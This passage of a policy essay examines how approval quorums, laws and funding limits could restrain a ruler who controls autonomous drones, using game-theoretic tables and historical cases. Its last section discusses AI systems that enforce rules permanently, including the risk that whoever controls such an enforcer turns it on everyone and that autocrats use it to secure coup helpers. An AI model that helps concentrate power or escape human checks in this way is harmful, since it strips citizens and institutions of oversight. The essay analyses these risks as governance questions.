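Myerson's result depends on the leader needing voluntary help in battle. A ruler with enough ungated drones doesn't need the captains and has no reason to give them a court. But until those drones are ready, the ruler does need a minister to sign the orders, some engineers, and a few generals who won't interfere. All of them should expect the ruler to drop them afterwards, since nobody could then make the ruler pay them. So even the ruler's friends have a selfish reason to defend the approval rule, though they may not see it in time. Myerson mentions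 Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who abused their own courtiers, and argues that the early supporters of such tyrants must have failed to foresee how they would rule.

A court with no power of its own is not enough to bind a ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over power and resources. An approver who also runs the army's bases or controls its budget can still act against the ruler after he acquires drones that need no authorization.

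### When removing the check pays

Let d be the chance that somebody stops a ruler who tries to remove the check. Let G be what the ruler gains by succeeding and L what the ruler loses if stopped. Removing the check pays if

(1 − d)G > dL

The check therefore stands only when d is greater than G / (G + L). This threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so the units don't matter.

| Situation | Gain | Loss | The check stands if the chance of being stopped is above |
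|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss are equal | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Opponents can't do the ruler much harm | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| The prize is much larger | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Both of these | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Gain and loss are equal, but leaving the check alone costs the ruler 8 | 10 | 10 | 90% |

The last row is the cornered ruler, for whom obeying the rule could mean prison.

A promise alone hardly affects any of these numbers. A lock can raise d, provided removing it is slow and visible and several groups respond together. Schelling borrows a comparison from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who said that anyone can break a jeweller's plate-glass window, but not without an uproar. Like the lock, the window gives protection only if people respond when it is broken.

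Suppose the courts, the army and the civil service each have an independent 30% chance of stopping the ruler if they try, and the ruler's possible gain and loss from removing the check are equal. If only one of them tries, d is 0.3, and the ruler can expect to come out ahead by removing the check. If all three try, d is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the ruler can expect to lose. A broken lock can help bring about that joint response because all three can see it on the same day and know that the others have seen it too, whereas a vague promise to use drones responsibly gives them no such shared signal.

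Automation makes this harder by shrinking L, the loss opponents can impose, because a strike does little damage to a government whose offices and factories run without staff. If L is only 2, three groups aren't enough, and even five give 83.2%, just short of the required 83.3%. Six would be enough, but a country may not have six. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he considers a tail risk, that AI as capable as people could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. A ruler who could live on the income from state-owned automated industry would escape the kind of constraint that held William III. Charles I came close to this in the 1630s, when higher customs duties almost let him govern without calling Parliament.

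### Whom the ruler wants to reassure

A ruler could have several reasons to accept a check, and each depends on a different audience believing in it.

| Audience | What the ruler wants from it | What it would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Bases, technology and joint operations | That the drones they help to build need a quorum |
| Generals | Loyalty, and no coup of their own | That the ruler isn't building a private force |
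| Domestic rivals | Acceptance of election results | That nobody in government has ungated drones, even in a secret programme |
| Successors | Restraint towards the ruler after leaving office | Very little, since they will own the fleet |
| Foreign states | No attack made out of fear of being attacked | That no one person can launch the drones |

The generals are best placed to check whether the approval requirement holds. They run the fleet, can test whether a drone works without its approvals, and would probably notice if someone diverted drones, explosives or trained staff to another force. Allies who supply parts can inspect some factories. Domestic rivals depend on what the government lets them see, so the ruler would do better to include them among the approvers, with their own technicians, than to publish assurances.

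Foreign states would find the rule hardest to verify. A neighbour would be reassured to know that a surprise attack needs three signatures, but inspecting the drones closely enough to be sure would also show it how to defeat them. A sealed design such as flexHEG might eventually let it check the rule without seeing much else. Even then, a ruler may not want an enemy to know about the rule, because the enemy could try to block a response by killing the five people who can sign. The ruler may also want the enemy to expect instant retaliation, and publicising the quorum would make that less believable.

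All of these audiences can check that a drone has a lock more easily than they can check that the ruler has no drones without one. For most of them, the lock is therefore weak evidence about a ruler who has other factories, but much better evidence about one who clearly has none.

Rulers may also want an authorization requirement for their own safety. Some lorries carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and Schelling compares these lorries to bank vaults with time locks. Threatening the driver is pointless if the driver can't open the doors. Similarly, plotters who hold a head of government at gunpoint can't use the drones if two other approvers have to agree. This deters plotters only if they believe it beforehand, so the rule has to be public.

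### Tying one's own hands or somebody else's

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to ignore any later order to untie him, and stops their ears with wax. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of a person limiting their own future choices, and many writers have applied it to constitutions. *Ulysses Unbound* (2009) traces the idea to Spinoza, who admired the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law.

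Elster came to doubt the comparison. A friend, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* calls the comparison "abortive" as an account of how a people could impose a constitution on itself, and adds that Elster had largely come to agree. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), Elster asks whether a legislature that writes a constitution is limiting itself or limiting others to increase its own freedom.

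The timing of a rule on drones is some evidence of a leader's intentions. A head of government who adopts a three-of-five rule in the first month of a five-year term is limited by it for nearly the whole term, while one who adopts it a month before leaving office limits mainly the successor. The country may gain just as much from the later rule, but adopting it is not evidence of the outgoing leader's good intentions. It could even extend the leader's power. An outgoing head of government who appointed five loyal friends as the approvers for 20 years would give them a veto over the next four governments' use of the fleet.

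Ulysses also had a crew who followed his first order rather than his later ones. A ruler's engineers would have to do the same, but unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, the ruler can dismiss them.

### A directive, a statute and a constitutional rule

The law can give the engineers a reason to refuse. It is easier to turn down an illegal order than an unwelcome one, and an engineer who has to choose between the ruler and the approvers can point to the text. North and Weingast observe that a rule has very different effects if the ruler can readily revise it. An approval rule for American drones could have three kinds of legal support:

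| Support | Who can change it | How quickly | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The defence secretary or the president | Within a day | Perhaps nothing, if the change is secret |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress with the president, or two thirds of both houses against a veto | Usually months | Public votes, though parts of a defence law can be classified |
| Constitutional rule | Normally two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states | Usually years | Votes in at least 38 states |

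The Pentagon's current rule on autonomous weapons is a directive, which does almost nothing to restrain the people who issue it. Backing such a directive with a lock in the drones would help a little, because engineers would need time to change the drones after the defence secretary had changed the directive. But the engineers would be acting lawfully, so the approvers would have no grounds to stop them.

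To remove a requirement set by statute, the ruler has to win a public vote or break the law. A constitutional rule is harder to change, though the process can be quick. In 1971 the American states ratified the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 in about 100 days. A demanding procedure also doesn't help if the ruler controls the people who vote on amendments. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms from the constitution. A constitutional rule also has to use general language, so that it doesn't need amending whenever a chip changes. It could require independent bodies to consent to the use of force inside the country, and leave the rules on keys and firmware to a statute.

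The English device of short grants would make a statute stronger. To tighten the rules on drones against a president's wishes, Congress has to override a veto, which 34 loyal senators can prevent. If permission to operate the fleet expired every year, the president would need a majority in both houses to renew it. The American constitution already limits funding for the army to two years at a time. Funding limits alone are a weak restraint on drones the state has already bought, since a coup might take only days, so the key to the weights should expire on the same date as the funding. However, a deadlocked legislature could then disarm the country by accident.

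In 1689 Parliament also banned any standing army in peacetime without its consent. Cox argues that this forced a king who wanted to crush Parliament to break the law early, while he was still assembling his troops, which gave his opponents more time to organise. A drone law could similarly ban preparations by making it a crime to order chips with an unapproved root of trust, keep a readable copy of the weights, or train a targeting model without the auditors. Schelling gives similar advice about threats in general, because a small penalty for an early step is more credible than a huge one at the end. In his example, a man who means to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

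### Letting machines enforce the rule

All these laws still need people to enforce them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially any intellectual work that people do. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and disagree about what the founders wanted. An AI system could store the founders' rules in many places and correct any damaged copy. Its operators could design it to apply the rules as the founders intended and reset it if its goals began to change. The three researchers think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if the leading powers set it up and made it strong enough to defeat any challenger. They assume that its makers can get the AI to pursue the goals they choose,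 which nobody can yet do reliably.

Such an institution could enforce a ban on successor weapons that lack the check. It could monitor chip plants, training runs and factories everywhere, and shut down any that tried to make drones without it. The ban would cover the next fleet as well as the current one, which no lock inside a drone can do. It would also solve the ruler's own problem, because a promise that a machine is certain to enforce is as reliable as the machine.

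Somebody has to build and run the enforcer, and whoever holds its weights, signs its firmware and supplies its chips could turn it on everyone else. A system able to stop a ruler from making 2,000 drones is a more dangerous weapon than the drones. Requiring a quorum to control its weights, firmware and chips raises the same questions about a much more powerful machine. Before anyone switches the enforcer on, the ruler's engineers might also leave out the ban or add an exception for the ruler.

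An autocrat could use the same technology to rule without a court. Myerson's leader needs captains who can depose him because nothing else makes his promises believable. If an AI system that nobody could override guaranteed their wages, they would fight for him without having any power over him. Reliable enforcement lets a ruler make binding promises to anyone, including people who help with a coup.

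Permanence is also dangerous when the rule is bad. The Persian law that Spinoza admired comes from the Book of Daniel, in which King Darius signs a decree at his officials' request and then finds that it condemns Daniel. He spends the day trying to save him, but no one may change the decree, so he has Daniel thrown to the lions. An approval rule could go wrong by, for instance, naming a court that later becomes corrupt, or defining a drone so narrowly that the rule doesn't cover the weapons of 2060. If a fault this serious had a 1% chance of appearing each year, the chance of at least one over a century would be 63%.

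The founders could let the rule expire after 20 years or allow a very large majority to amend it. Davidson's interviewer suggested requiring 90% of citizens to approve changes to a military AI's principles. That threshold would let 11% of voters keep a disastrous rule in force, but if the threshold were 60%, a popular ruler could abolish a good rule after a single successful campaign.
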